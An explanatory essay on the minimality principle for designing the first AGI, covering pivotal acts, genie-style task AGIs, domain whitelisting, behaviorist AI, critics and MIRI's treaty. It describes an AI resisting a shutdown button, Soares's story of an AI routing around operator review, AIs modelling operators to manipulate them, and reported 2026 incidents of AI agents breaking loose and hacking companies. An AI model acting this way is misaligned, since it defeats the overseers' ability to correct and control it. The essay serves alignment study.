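# The minimality principle: using the least dangerous thinking that the first AGI's task requires

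## What the minimality principle says

The minimality principle, also called the "Principle of Least Everything", is a rule for designing the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to reason and act across most domains. Of the plans that would accomplish its task, the AGI should carry out the one that requires the least dangerous thinking, and it should do as little dangerous thinking as that plan allows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, set out the principle in a three-paragraph text, *Minimality principle*. He last edited it on 19 October 2017, and it is now on LessWrong.

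He wrote it for Arbital, a website for explanatory articles that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. By the time the project ended in 2017, Yudkowsky had written roughly 250,000 words there, mostly about AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that it is a good idea to run. The team behind the forum LessWrong later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to the forum, and had announced the move by 20 February 2025 in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

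Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* defines a principle as a broad wish about the whole AI that has already shaped more than one specific design proposal and that more than one person thinks is a good idea. Minimality had shaped proposals for goals that a bounded effort can fully meet, AIs that settle for an adequate solution, and AIs that do without detailed models of minds. Most of the principle's content is in these proposals, which is why three paragraphs could be enough to state it.

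### The two rules

Yudkowsky assumes that somebody is building the first AGI, that other projects are close behind, and that if nothing changes, one of the later AGIs will destroy the world, about six months after the first on his illustrative timetable. The first AGI therefore has to perform a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. A harmless machine that changed nothing would not stop the later AGIs from being built. But in this setting, each small increase in an AI's power also makes it slightly more dangerous, so the builders hold the result fixed and minimise the danger of achieving it.

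MIRI, the institute of the principle's author, has since changed its position and now argues that all AI development should stop until somebody solves the alignment problem. It therefore currently opposes starting the kind of project the principle is meant to advise.

One of the two rules governs the choice of plan. Before the AI does anything, people should compare the candidate plans by the thinking each would require of it. The other rule applies inside the AI once it is running. Some kinds of thinking may be dangerous but occasionally necessary, and the AI should use them as rarely as possible. Yudkowsky's example is a search for strategies across every domain at once, which he would make rare and visible to the programmers. Arbital's one-line summary combines both rules: the first AGI should save the world with the "least amount of the least dangerous cognition".

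However, using a less dangerous kind of thinking can mean using more of it. One plan might need a very dangerous kind of thought once, while another needs a mildly dangerous kind ten thousand times. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to weigh one against the other.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that the least dangerous plan under the first rule need not be the one with the fewest physical actions that look risky in the ordinary sense. A cautious engineer would rank plans by what happens in the world and put anything with explosives or novel machinery near the bottom. Part of the reason for ranking them differently, according to *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, another of his pages on LessWrong, is that an AGI strong enough to do anything pivotal is already very close to one that would destroy the world if somebody removed its internal limiters. Picking a plan with gentle-looking outputs does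 not make such an AGI weak, but the builders can still influence whether it ever runs the kind of thinking that would misdirect its strength.

The first of two plans to compare comes from Arbital. In it, an AI designs and deploys molecular nanotechnology, machinery that works at the scale of single molecules. Its operators ask for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed, and the AI works out how to build one without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers to work on alignment and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, which gives the researchers about 190 years for each week that passes outside. This is about as drastic as a physical intervention can be, but the AI's thinking is about chemistry, scanning and computer hardware, and it doesn't need to know what would persuade anyone of anything.

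Suppose an AGI only writes memos advising a government on how to persuade its rivals to halt their own AGI projects. Useful memos would require the AI to predict accurately how particular ministers and generals will react to particular arguments, and to search for the arguments that move them. The same model of people and the same search would also work on the operators who read the memos. A similar problem arises even when an AI is only explaining something. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as an open problem how an AI could explain things to its programmers without choosing, from everything it might tell them, whatever scores highest as an "explanation".

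The first rule favors the nanotechnology. A reader might object, with two good reasons, that the advantage is not clear-cut.

 

Arbital also lists as unsolved how to specify a brain simulation accurately enough that the simulated person is not psychotic, and it is hard to see how an AI that knows almost nothing about minds would check for that. The ranking also leaves out ordinary accidents and misuse, though molecular nanotechnology would be dangerous in human hands even without a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky's ranking holds if misdirected thinking is by far the larger risk, which he assumes without argument in the three paragraphs.

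### Task-directed AGI

A task-directed AGI fits the principle. It follows a series of orders from people, each of which can be completed with a limited amount of effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A genie ordered to cure a cancer works on that cancer and finishes, while a sovereign decides for itself whether to work on curing cancer next. People using a genie therefore still have to work out which short-term tasks lead to a good future. MIRI's thinking seems to have moved from sovereigns to something like genies. A commenter under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post about MIRI's past strategy, tentatively dates the switch to around 2016.

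Arbital gives four reasons why a safe genie might be easier to build than a safe sovereign, each of which depends on a condition. One is that a genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, provided that it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Another, the closest of the four to the minimality principle, is that a genie can work with less power. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could, whereas builders could in principle hold a genie to the level that its tasks require, if they can solve the safety problems involved in doing so.

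The other two concern the orders themselves. A task can be finished within a limited region of space and time, so long as the AGI doesn't keep preferring the outcome more as it puts in more effort. A task may also be easier to describe. Conveying what "cure cancer" means, with no dead patients or other side effects, is difficult, but it might still be simpler than conveying everything that people value. That helps only if the users can think of tasks that are both describable and pivotal. Overall, the difficulty might drop, in the page's words, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

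The drawback of a genie is that it tempts its users. A sovereign tempts people mainly while they are developing it, when they may not yet hold any special power over others. A genie takes orders for as long as it runs, so whoever gives the orders can ask for something selfish at any time. None of the four reasons addresses this problem, and an AGI that follows instructions more reliably makes it worse. Yudkowsky also worried that researchers who start by thinking about genies may dismiss some problems too early. He advised them to think about sovereigns first, list every problem they found, and only then check which of those problems a genie makes easier.

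Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that genies add little safety and have a serious practical drawback. He suggested taking any genie that behaves safely while it consults people, and building a copy that consults them only occasionally and otherwise predicts what they would have answered. The copy would fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if the copy predicted wrongly. Christiano expected wrong predictions to be regrettable but seldom deadly, since even a rough model of a user is enough to predict that the user would not order their own death. The original genie needs a person involved in every medium-term and long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. He also doubted that an AI could carry out orders at all without predicting its user about as well as the copy does.

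Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI might make a burrito with few side effects even if it could not predict what people would think of the long-run impact of AI burrito-making on society. He feared that strong optimisation would find a proposal that people would mistakenly approve and that would kill them. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build than such a cautious AI, but gave some probability to the two being almost equally hard.

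Much of this depends on whether a good model of people is a convenience or a hazard. Christiano's copy is efficient because it constantly consults its model of the user, which is a drawback under the minimality principle. But if he is right that no AI can follow orders without such a model, the nanotechnology plan loses much of its advantage over the memos.

### The other three principles

Minimality is one of four principles that Arbital lists. The plainest of the others is the understandability principle, which says that the more you understand of what goes on inside your AI, the more likely you are to succeed in aligning it. LessWrong's *Understandability principle*, which Rob Bensinger last edited in March 2017, acknowledges that in its broadest sense this may verge on an "applause light", a phrase that wins assent without telling anyone what to do. But it matters for minimality, because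 nobody can limit the number of dangerous thoughts in a machine without being able to identify them.

Separation from hyperexistential risk concerns outcomes worse than everyone's death. On LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that contains an exact representation of human values, a function V that it tries to maximise. A single flipped sign would make it maximise −V and so seek the world that scores lowest on V. Even with the sign intact, anyone who wanted to extort something from the AGI would know that the most effective threat is to bring about that world.

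He considers having the builders add a decoy term, W, that makes the appearance of a certain meaningless string on a piece of paper the worst possible event, so that an AGI with a flipped sign would merely fill the universe with paper. This fails because a working AGI would notice that only W makes the event likely, and would leave W out of its successor. His deeper remedy is for an early task-directed AGI never to represent complete human values. Minimality supports the same restriction for a different reason, since a full account of human values involves a great deal of thinking about people that an engineering task does not require.

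The minimality principle is most easily confused with the non-adversarial principle. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* says that an AGI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict, and that nobody should run a computation that searches for ways to hurt the operators, even if they expect the search to find nothing. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* accordingly sorts safety measures into three kinds. Directing an AGI means getting it to want the right thing in some domain. Limiting it means getting it not to think or act in domains where it is not aligned. Opposing it means assuming that it would do wrong if it could, and trying to stop it from succeeding.

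A button that suspends the AI to disk illustrates the difference between directing, limiting and opposing. Directing requires an AI that wants the button to exist and wants its setting to follow the operators' decisions. The AI must also have no wish to influence those decisions, and must want only an orderly suspension once the button is pressed. Limiting requires an AI that does not think about the button at all, because the subject is not on its list of approved ones. Opposing means installing a lever in the computing centre that cuts the electricity if the AI fails to suspend. Arbital compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though no sensible plan involves a meltdown.

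Directing and limiting are both unsolved here. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so while switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, and this reason returns in new forms when its builders try to remove it. If they make it want a shutdown button to exist, it still has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to stop people from wanting it. If they add a desire to shut down after the button is pressed, it has a reason to create a second agent to fetch the coffee. Keeping the AI from thinking about the button is also difficult, because the best explanation of what it observes includes the button.

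Minimality works mostly by limiting searches, and it covers more of them than the non-adversarial principle, under which the AGI should never search for a way around its operators' safeguards. Minimality also means running fewer of the searches that the operators ordered and hope will succeed, such as a search through every field of engineering for a way to build the brain scanner. This is because, as the coffee example shows, even a search that people want tends by default to bring unwanted subsearches.

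If each broad search has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong like this, ten searches carry about a 1 per cent chance of at least one failure, and a thousand carry about a 63 per cent chance. This assumes that the failures are independent, which favours the case for running fewer searches. If a single flaw in the AI's goals sends every broad search astray in the same way, the first is nearly as dangerous as the thousandth. In that case, running few searches helps mainly because people can check them. Yudkowsky would have operators approve each search and validate its results before the AI continues, which they can do properly for ten searches but hardly for a thousand.

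## The task that sets the minimum

A useless object can satisfy an instruction only to minimise dangerous thinking. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is absolutely safe, but nobody can use it for anything that matters. Yudkowsky uses a sponge instead in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe.

The task therefore sets the minimum for how dangerous the AI's thinking has to be. Of the plans that would be enough to end the danger from later AGIs, the builders should choose the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. A rock does no dangerous thinking, but it doesn't qualify because it can't end the danger from later AGIs.

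Nobody knows how to measure D, so people can only rank plans by it. Even so, adding a plan to S can lower the minimum but never raise it. Anyone who finds a sufficient plan that requires less dangerous thinking has made the first AGI safer without solving any part of alignment.

### What counts as pivotal

Arbital's test for whether a plan suffices is the billion-year definition of a pivotal act. Arbital warns against stretching the term, because people with a favourite project will want to. Suppose a funder offers grants for "AI safety", and a researcher applies to study how robotic cars will put truckers out of work. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are worse at avoiding an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but trucking is only one small influence among very many on whether an arms race happens.

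Arbital compares the situation to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal.

A theorem-proving oracle fails the test. Its builders seal it off so that it can output only formal proofs of theorems they chose beforehand, and they delete each proof once a machine has checked it. People learn only that the theorem is provable. This is about as harmless as a powerful AI could be, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose provability would save the world. The oracle would advance mathematics, and the race to build AGI would go on as before. Arbital puts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same class, and the proof produced with AI in November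 2026 did not end the race either.

The oracle fails because of the situation it would be used in. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2021 by imagining that aliens had promised an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one hard conjecture. In that case, he said, a fairly shallow theorem-prover might lead to safety.

Uploading the fifty researchers counts as a pivotal act, even though they might still fail to solve alignment. They would think 10,000 times faster than normal, so a six-month lead over the next project would give each of them 5,000 years to work. Without the uploads, the attempt would be rushed, and the people making it would work no faster than their competitors. The advantage would be largest for theory, because any experiment on machinery outside the simulation would seem to the researchers to run 10,000 times too slowly.

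### Yudkowsky's ranking of tasks

In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the choice of task in a long written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more optimistic than he was. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had AGI. The pivotal act would have to happen in that period, and he wanted it to be the "least dangerous, most easily aligned" thing to do with an AGI that was still powerful enough.

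Ngo suggested having the AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require so much alignment to begin with that it would make more sense to perform some other pivotal act first. He hoped humanity could get by with running a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he called lethally dangerous but less so than having it solve alignment. To solve alignment, an AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than nanotechnology.

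Ngo wondered whether having an AI solve an intellectual problem might be safer than having it achieve something in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever the programmers call it. He said the danger comes from making a powerful mind think about a subject in which harmful strategies lie close to the useful ones. He guessed that the first workable alignment scheme would be 98 per cent keeping the AI from thinking about such subjects, and 2 per cent getting it to think about one of them without finding a strategy that kills everyone.

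Nanotechnology is the safer task here too, although Yudkowsky's own catastrophe scenario relies on it. *AGI Ruin* describes how an AI might kill everyone by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory, persuading somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and eventually putting self-replicating machines in every human bloodstream. The task he ranks as safer would give the AI exactly this expertise. But if any AI strong enough for a pivotal act could acquire it anyway, the tasks differ in how much they teach the AI about its operators and about building other AIs.

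His usual example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanosystems and use them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He told Ngo that he did not plan to do this. The machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world, which would take far more alignment work than necessary, and he had in mind another act that would be easier to align. He did not name it because it too was far outside what is politically acceptable. Melting GPUs showed how powerful a pivotal act had to be, though *AGI Ruin* calls it a "mild overestimate". He added that if it were not an overestimate, it would be the minimal task itself, and he could not have disowned it.

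Yudkowsky keeps the actual candidate secret, which protects him from some outrage, but nobody else can check the ranking where it matters most. Readers have only his word that a less dangerous sufficient task exists.

AI companies have meanwhile started at the other end of his ranking. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of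 the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

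This does not refute the ranking, which concerns minds far more powerful than the models of 2026. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in such minds, so an uneventful start would not reassure him. But this does take a choice away from whoever builds the first AGI, because a system that grows out of a company where AI does much of the research will have had long practice at designing AI, one of the subjects he most wanted it to avoid.

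### "Minimal aligned AGI"

Two months after Yudkowsky last edited the principle, his institute, MIRI, made it part of a global strategy in its December fundraising appeal. MIRI (2017) worked backward from a good long-run future, repeatedly asking what would most likely have come just before.

Such a future would need a stable period in which people could work out what they want without hurrying. Before that, somebody would have to end the "acute risk period", the years in which AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time. MIRI thought this would take some new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was for a task-directed AGI to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering jobs. This would require a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed to end the risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult, and considerably harder with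 each extra capability.

Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, explained that the phrase meant developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it as few capabilities as possible. Some readers had taken it to mean a *minimally* aligned AGI, built with as little safety work as possible and launched at once. Bensinger said a good plan should still work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than its builders intended. An AI that is safe only because it is weak would not meet that standard. He also told readers that the steps described how things would probably have gone if they went well, and were not a plan for MIRI to build an AGI itself.

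The project that built this AGI would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead to spend a long time on safety. Its developers would also have to be able to explain what all the important computation in the system was doing. In 2017, MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions for running such an AGI. Events in 2026 did not suggest that the leading companies were getting closer to meeting them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July.

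### Objections to planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But in two essays in 2022 he argued that an AGI company should not plan to shut the others down by force, because the plan does damage long before any AGI exists to carry it out.

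The company would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and such people would find it hard to trust one another as the staff grew. Employees who left would take word of the plan with them. Rivals would then fear for their equipment and their safety, and would race harder and take more risks. Once the company had a powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. A ranking by D(p) leaves out all of these problems because none of them comes from what the AI thinks.

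Critch also argued that even if somebody must stop the other projects, it need not be the first AGI's owners. On the way to AGI, a company will probably develop other startling capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders can then help to regulate. Critch even favoured humanity having devices that could disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, so long as AGI developers were not the ones planning to build them. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of such a system, the result could be as decisive as a pivotal act without any single actor having performed one, which he called a pivotal process.

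One commenter replied that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that people who favour unilateral action know institutions could help in principle, but doubt that anyone can persuade those institutions in time. Another pointed out that a policy that causes little harm itself can still be followed by a great deal of harm. Early in the pandemic, American regulators held back COVID-19 tests, which prevented any harm from faulty tests but left people without tests. Extra steps might likewise slow the most careful AGI project while the careless ones caught up.

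In terms of the minimality principle, Critch is proposing additions to S, which can only help. But it matters who persuades the officials. If a company shows them what its system can do and they draw their own conclusions, the AI need not think about them at all. If the company asks the AI how to win them over, the AI has to think about them, as the memo-writing AGI does.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected to the idea that S has a boundary. He argues that the term "pivotal act" artificially divides a continuous range of actions and pushes people towards heroics. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the plant, but nuclear plants get most of their safety from many layers of ordinary protection, and Kulveit expects the same of AI. Ten independent measures that each removed a tenth of the remaining risk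 would together remove about 65 per cent of the original risk, though none would count as pivotal.

A defender of the term answered that AGI is too unlike earlier events for general lessons about complex systems to settle much, and that the present will not lead smoothly to a good future unless people deliberately steer it there. Another participant said that many helpful-sounding plans would not end the danger, even if they were all combined.

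Much depends on whether the world faces the danger once or repeatedly. Kulveit's layers do well against a danger faced only once. But suppose the world faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction every year. Its chance of lasting fifty years is then about 0.5 per cent, and halving the annual risk raises this only to about 8 per cent. Arbital's deck of cards assumes a recurring danger, so something eventually has to stop the dealing or change the deck. Many small measures could also do that, if they kept pushing the annual risk down towards zero.

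### Whether people could do it without an AGI

All of this assumes that the act requires an AGI. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if it did not, people could do it immediately, but he knew of no such act within human power. *AGI Ruin* makes the stronger claim that no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal. The one exception it allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software. Without that, if all the powerful actors held back from building AGI, they would only delay the disaster.

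Since 2023 MIRI has been working for something close to this exception. Its leaders had previously put much more hope in using aligned AI to prevent others from building dangerous AI. They changed their minds partly because they increasingly doubted that technical solutions would arrive in time, and partly because, after ChatGPT was released, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. That reaction is some evidence for Critch's prediction that impressive systems would win over outsiders.

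*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, stated that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. That November, MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later.

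Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to move it to a monitored facility.

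Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and AI chips, and a technical body would adjust the thresholds over time. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to enforce, because new ideas are much harder for inspectors to find than chips are to count.

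If a halt like this would work, it belongs in S. It requires no thinking from an AGI, so its D is zero and the minimum is no AGI. On this reading, MIRI could campaign for a halt and still hold the minimality principle, but it had to change its estimate of what people can do without an AGI.

It is less clear whether a halt suffices. Arbital calls a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies a borderline case, and a halt that only provides more time needs a second step. MIRI hopes that researchers would use the time to learn how to design superhuman minds safely. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt this. They would first enhance human minds, for instance by uploading them, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Uploaded researchers would then again do the work, but human scientists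 would have to build the scanner. One critic on LessWrong complained that the treaty lacks a good exit plan, since it would also slow safety research on AI systems of the current kind.

MIRI called such policy efforts very unlikely to save the world, and pursued them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. A strict reading of the principle would then leave S with no reliable plan, and people would have to choose among plans that will probably fail. One reason to try the halt first is that failed negotiations would leave the world roughly where it was, whereas a misaligned AGI that attempts a pivotal act may leave nobody to try again. But a halt also has dangers that D does not measure. The draft treaty would let states, as a last resort, use targeted military force against facilities developing superintelligence, including those of countries that never signed.

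## Which thoughts are dangerous, and whether an AI can do without them

If people build an AGI and give it a task, it should do as little dangerous thinking as its plan allows under the principle's second rule. Its builders need to know which thoughts are dangerous and how to keep them rare. Yudkowsky's example is a search for strategies across every domain at once, and his other pages on Arbital add detailed thinking about minds. In both cases, the builders have to make an AI very good at one kind of thinking and poor at another, and Yudkowsky doubts that this is easy.

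### Searching one domain at a time

An AI designing a brain scanner faces mostly narrow questions. For example, it needs a resin that keeps its shape in the cold, so it searches only what it knows of chemistry. The search may return a poor resin, but it won't return anything other than a resin.

Suppose the scanner is too slow and chemistry offers no improvement. The AI could search for any way at all to speed it up. Better optics would be an answer, but so would taking over other people's computers or persuading the operators to loosen their definition of a finished scan. Arbital's statement of the principle requires operators to approve this kind of search beforehand and check it afterwards.

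Not running a search is safer than running it and checking the answer, because a harmful plan may look fine to whoever checks it. Arbital's *Limited AGI* sums up the precaution as "don't run the search", rather than making sure the search returns the correct answer.

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a longer list of such precautions in a work of fiction. The list concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Under "domaining", the AI works out only what its task requires and thinks about separate subjects separately. For example, it should not consult its model of the operators while it designs the head of a molecular manipulator. "Whitelisting" means listing the subjects the AI may think about instead of those it may not, so a subject nobody thought of is off limits by default. This is one way to act on his 98 per cent guess of 2021. Under "operator-looping",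 people do a vital piece of the thinking wherever they can without making the AI uselessly slow. The scanner's operators, for instance, could decide when a scan is good enough, so the AI would not have to predict what they will accept.

All of this takes human attention. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to open a new domain for modelling people once per second, with somebody checking every request by hand. At five minutes per check, the 86,400 daily requests would occupy 900 people working eight hours a day. If the checkers wrongly approved one request in 10,000, they would make about nine mistakes a day.

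The scheme is practical only if the AI seldom has to ask permission, which depends on how broadly the builders define each domain. If "engineering" is a single domain, requests will be rare, but a routine search will be almost as wide as the searches that need permission. If every branch of polymer chemistry is its own domain, there will be more requests than the checkers can handle. Yudkowsky doesn't say how broad a domain should be between these extremes.

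### An AI that does not model minds

A behaviorist AI models minds in no more detail than an approved class of models allows. Arbital lists five aims for this design. The first three are to make the AI less able to manipulate its programmers, to make self-improvement somewhat harder, and to keep the AI from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, since an AI that imagines such a mind in detail might start responding to its threats. The other two concern what Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of sentient beings that exist only inside a computation. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and so might some process inside the AI that is not a model of any human.

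One of the two designs Arbital sketches is a cleanly built AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to the approved models. Detection is hard because people affect so much else, including the delivery date of a part and the price of copper. The design may also need a test that certifies a computation is not a person. The test would have to be free of loopholes and still pass enough computations for the AI to work with.

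The other design is an AI that runs on known algorithms and does not improve itself. Its builders have shaped its abilities one by one, and it never became very good at modelling people. The builders mainly have to stop it from creating such models elsewhere, for example in a second agent it builds. The request every second comes from this design. The language models of 2026 resemble neither design, because they learn from text that people wrote.

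A behaviorist AI would know little about cognitive science, its programmers or itself. This would rule out several obvious ways of making progress on alignment, including having the AI learn what people mean by their orders. Most of the work of making a task-directed AGI safe would remain. Arbital still describes the idea as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build while leaving it capable of a pivotal act.

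The alignment researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave further reasons to avoid human models in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine using an AGI to design a new city's transit system. The engineers first run it on invented city data, and its designs look reasonable. That is decent evidence that the designs are good if the AGI has no model of human approval, but an AGI with such a model may have found a design that suits the reviewers more than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who prepares from past exam papers, whose high score is weaker evidence of knowing the subject. Even without human models, engineers who keep rejecting odd designs and adjusting the system will slowly select for designs that fool them, though Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

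Their other main concern is that bugs will probably make the first AGI somewhat different from what its builders intended, so they want every system close to the intended one to be safe too. A faulty AGI that knows a great deal about people is more likely to produce the worst outcomes, because those outcomes depend on knowing what people care about.

However, nobody can specify a good transit system without knowing something about the people who use it. Kumar and Garrabrant admit this, and add that even a puzzle carries some information about whoever set it. A written specification usually leaves out things that people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without modelling people. Oversight raises a similar problem, because an AI whose thinking people inspect and correct is likely to learn about those people. Behaviorism therefore suits the brain scanner better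 than the transit system, though the scanner's builders would still have to define a sane upload.

Paul Christiano thought behaviorist AI was so unlikely to matter that no one should work on it until they had run out of urgent problems. One of his objections was that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. That would seem to require a very well-coordinated group or world, and the failure of every reasonable alternative. This is a strong objection, and a world that well coordinated might prefer to halt AGI development.

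Christiano's other objection was that the restriction doesn't make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine engineers who had more or less solved the control of AI, but whose system became dangerous once it started thinking about people. He thought such a bug would be very frightening and would probably cause harm some other way. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs is a partial answer. They expect the first AGI to have faults, and a faulty AGI will find it harder to deceive people if it understands them poorly. Christiano's objection works against the view that behaviorism would make an unaligned AGI safe, but it is weaker against using behaviorism as a margin for error.

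### Whether abilities come apart

Arbital's account of limited AGI starts with the obstacles. An AGI's abilities to think about cars and about planes come from more general machinery, not separate handmade modules, so its builders can't simply make one strong and the other weak. They also can't assume that the AI has a "drive" or an "emotion" they could remove to limit its ambitions. Another obstacle is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. More ability helps with almost any goal, so a limited AI has reasons to become less limited, and according to Arbital, builders would probably have to remove those reasons throughout the system.

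In 2021, Yudkowsky gave Richard Ngo a similar argument about cars of different colours. A system that drives red cars very well has almost everything it needs to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven one. Its builders might get it to refuse blue cars, but leaving them out of its training would not make it incapable of driving them. He saw hints of this in the human brain, which has a visual cortex but no special region for designing cars, and in the language model GPT-3, which generalised more widely, from a simpler architecture, than he had argued for in earlier debates.

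Ngo thought that an AI might understand the world much better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Human motives reflect our ancestors' constant need to survive in a dangerous environment, but developers can train an AI on other tasks. For example, if they never train it to work for longer than a few days, it might interpret experimental data brilliantly but lose track of what it was doing after a month. He also doubted that an AI would come to model itself without strong pressure from training.

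Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran would be safer than one that does science actively, because planning an experiment means searching for actions with particular effects on the world. But he knew of no pivotal act that needs only such analysis. He told Ngo that people overestimate how separate abilities are because they don't know what the abilities have in common. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people underestimate how separate they are. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear.

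So both of them thought that some abilities can be separated and others can't. They disagreed about the particular abilities that a pivotal task needs. The example of cars of two colours can't settle that, because it assumes that the two skills are nearly identical. Developers' incentives are also a problem for Ngo's proposal, because an AI that loses track of long projects is less useful, and companies will want to train the weakness away.

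*Deep Deceptiveness* (Nate Soares, 2023) describes a subtler way for the separation to fail. In its story, an AI sends experiments to a biology laboratory, and its developers have trained it so that any thought leading towards deception shuts itself off. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The delays happen because the operators stop to review the lists, but the AI can't think about evading review. It can still translate the problem into an abstract network and search the network for a route, a general technique that has worked on other problems. The operators become points in the network, and their tendency to check things carefully becomes a number on a connection. The search returns a plan to wait for a certain weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. The AI has found a way around the operators, although no single step looked deceptive.

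Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely in its details, and a colleague asked him why the AI wouldn't take a more mundane route. But the story shows a weakness in keeping each search inside one domain, because almost any whitelist would include network problems, and nearly anything can be written as a network problem. Soares suggests that developers who want an AI never to think its way to deception should restrict it to a whitelist of domains, have it alert the operators whenever a clever new combination of methods makes success look much more likely, and keep a large staff to review those combinations. He thinks this is possible but requires a far better understanding of the AI's mind than people expect.

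### What experiments have shown

The simplest way to keep an AI from thinking about a subject is to never teach it that subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training. They then tested the models with questions about harmless facts that stand in for the dangerous ones.

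The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the withheld biology when the questions didn't list possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

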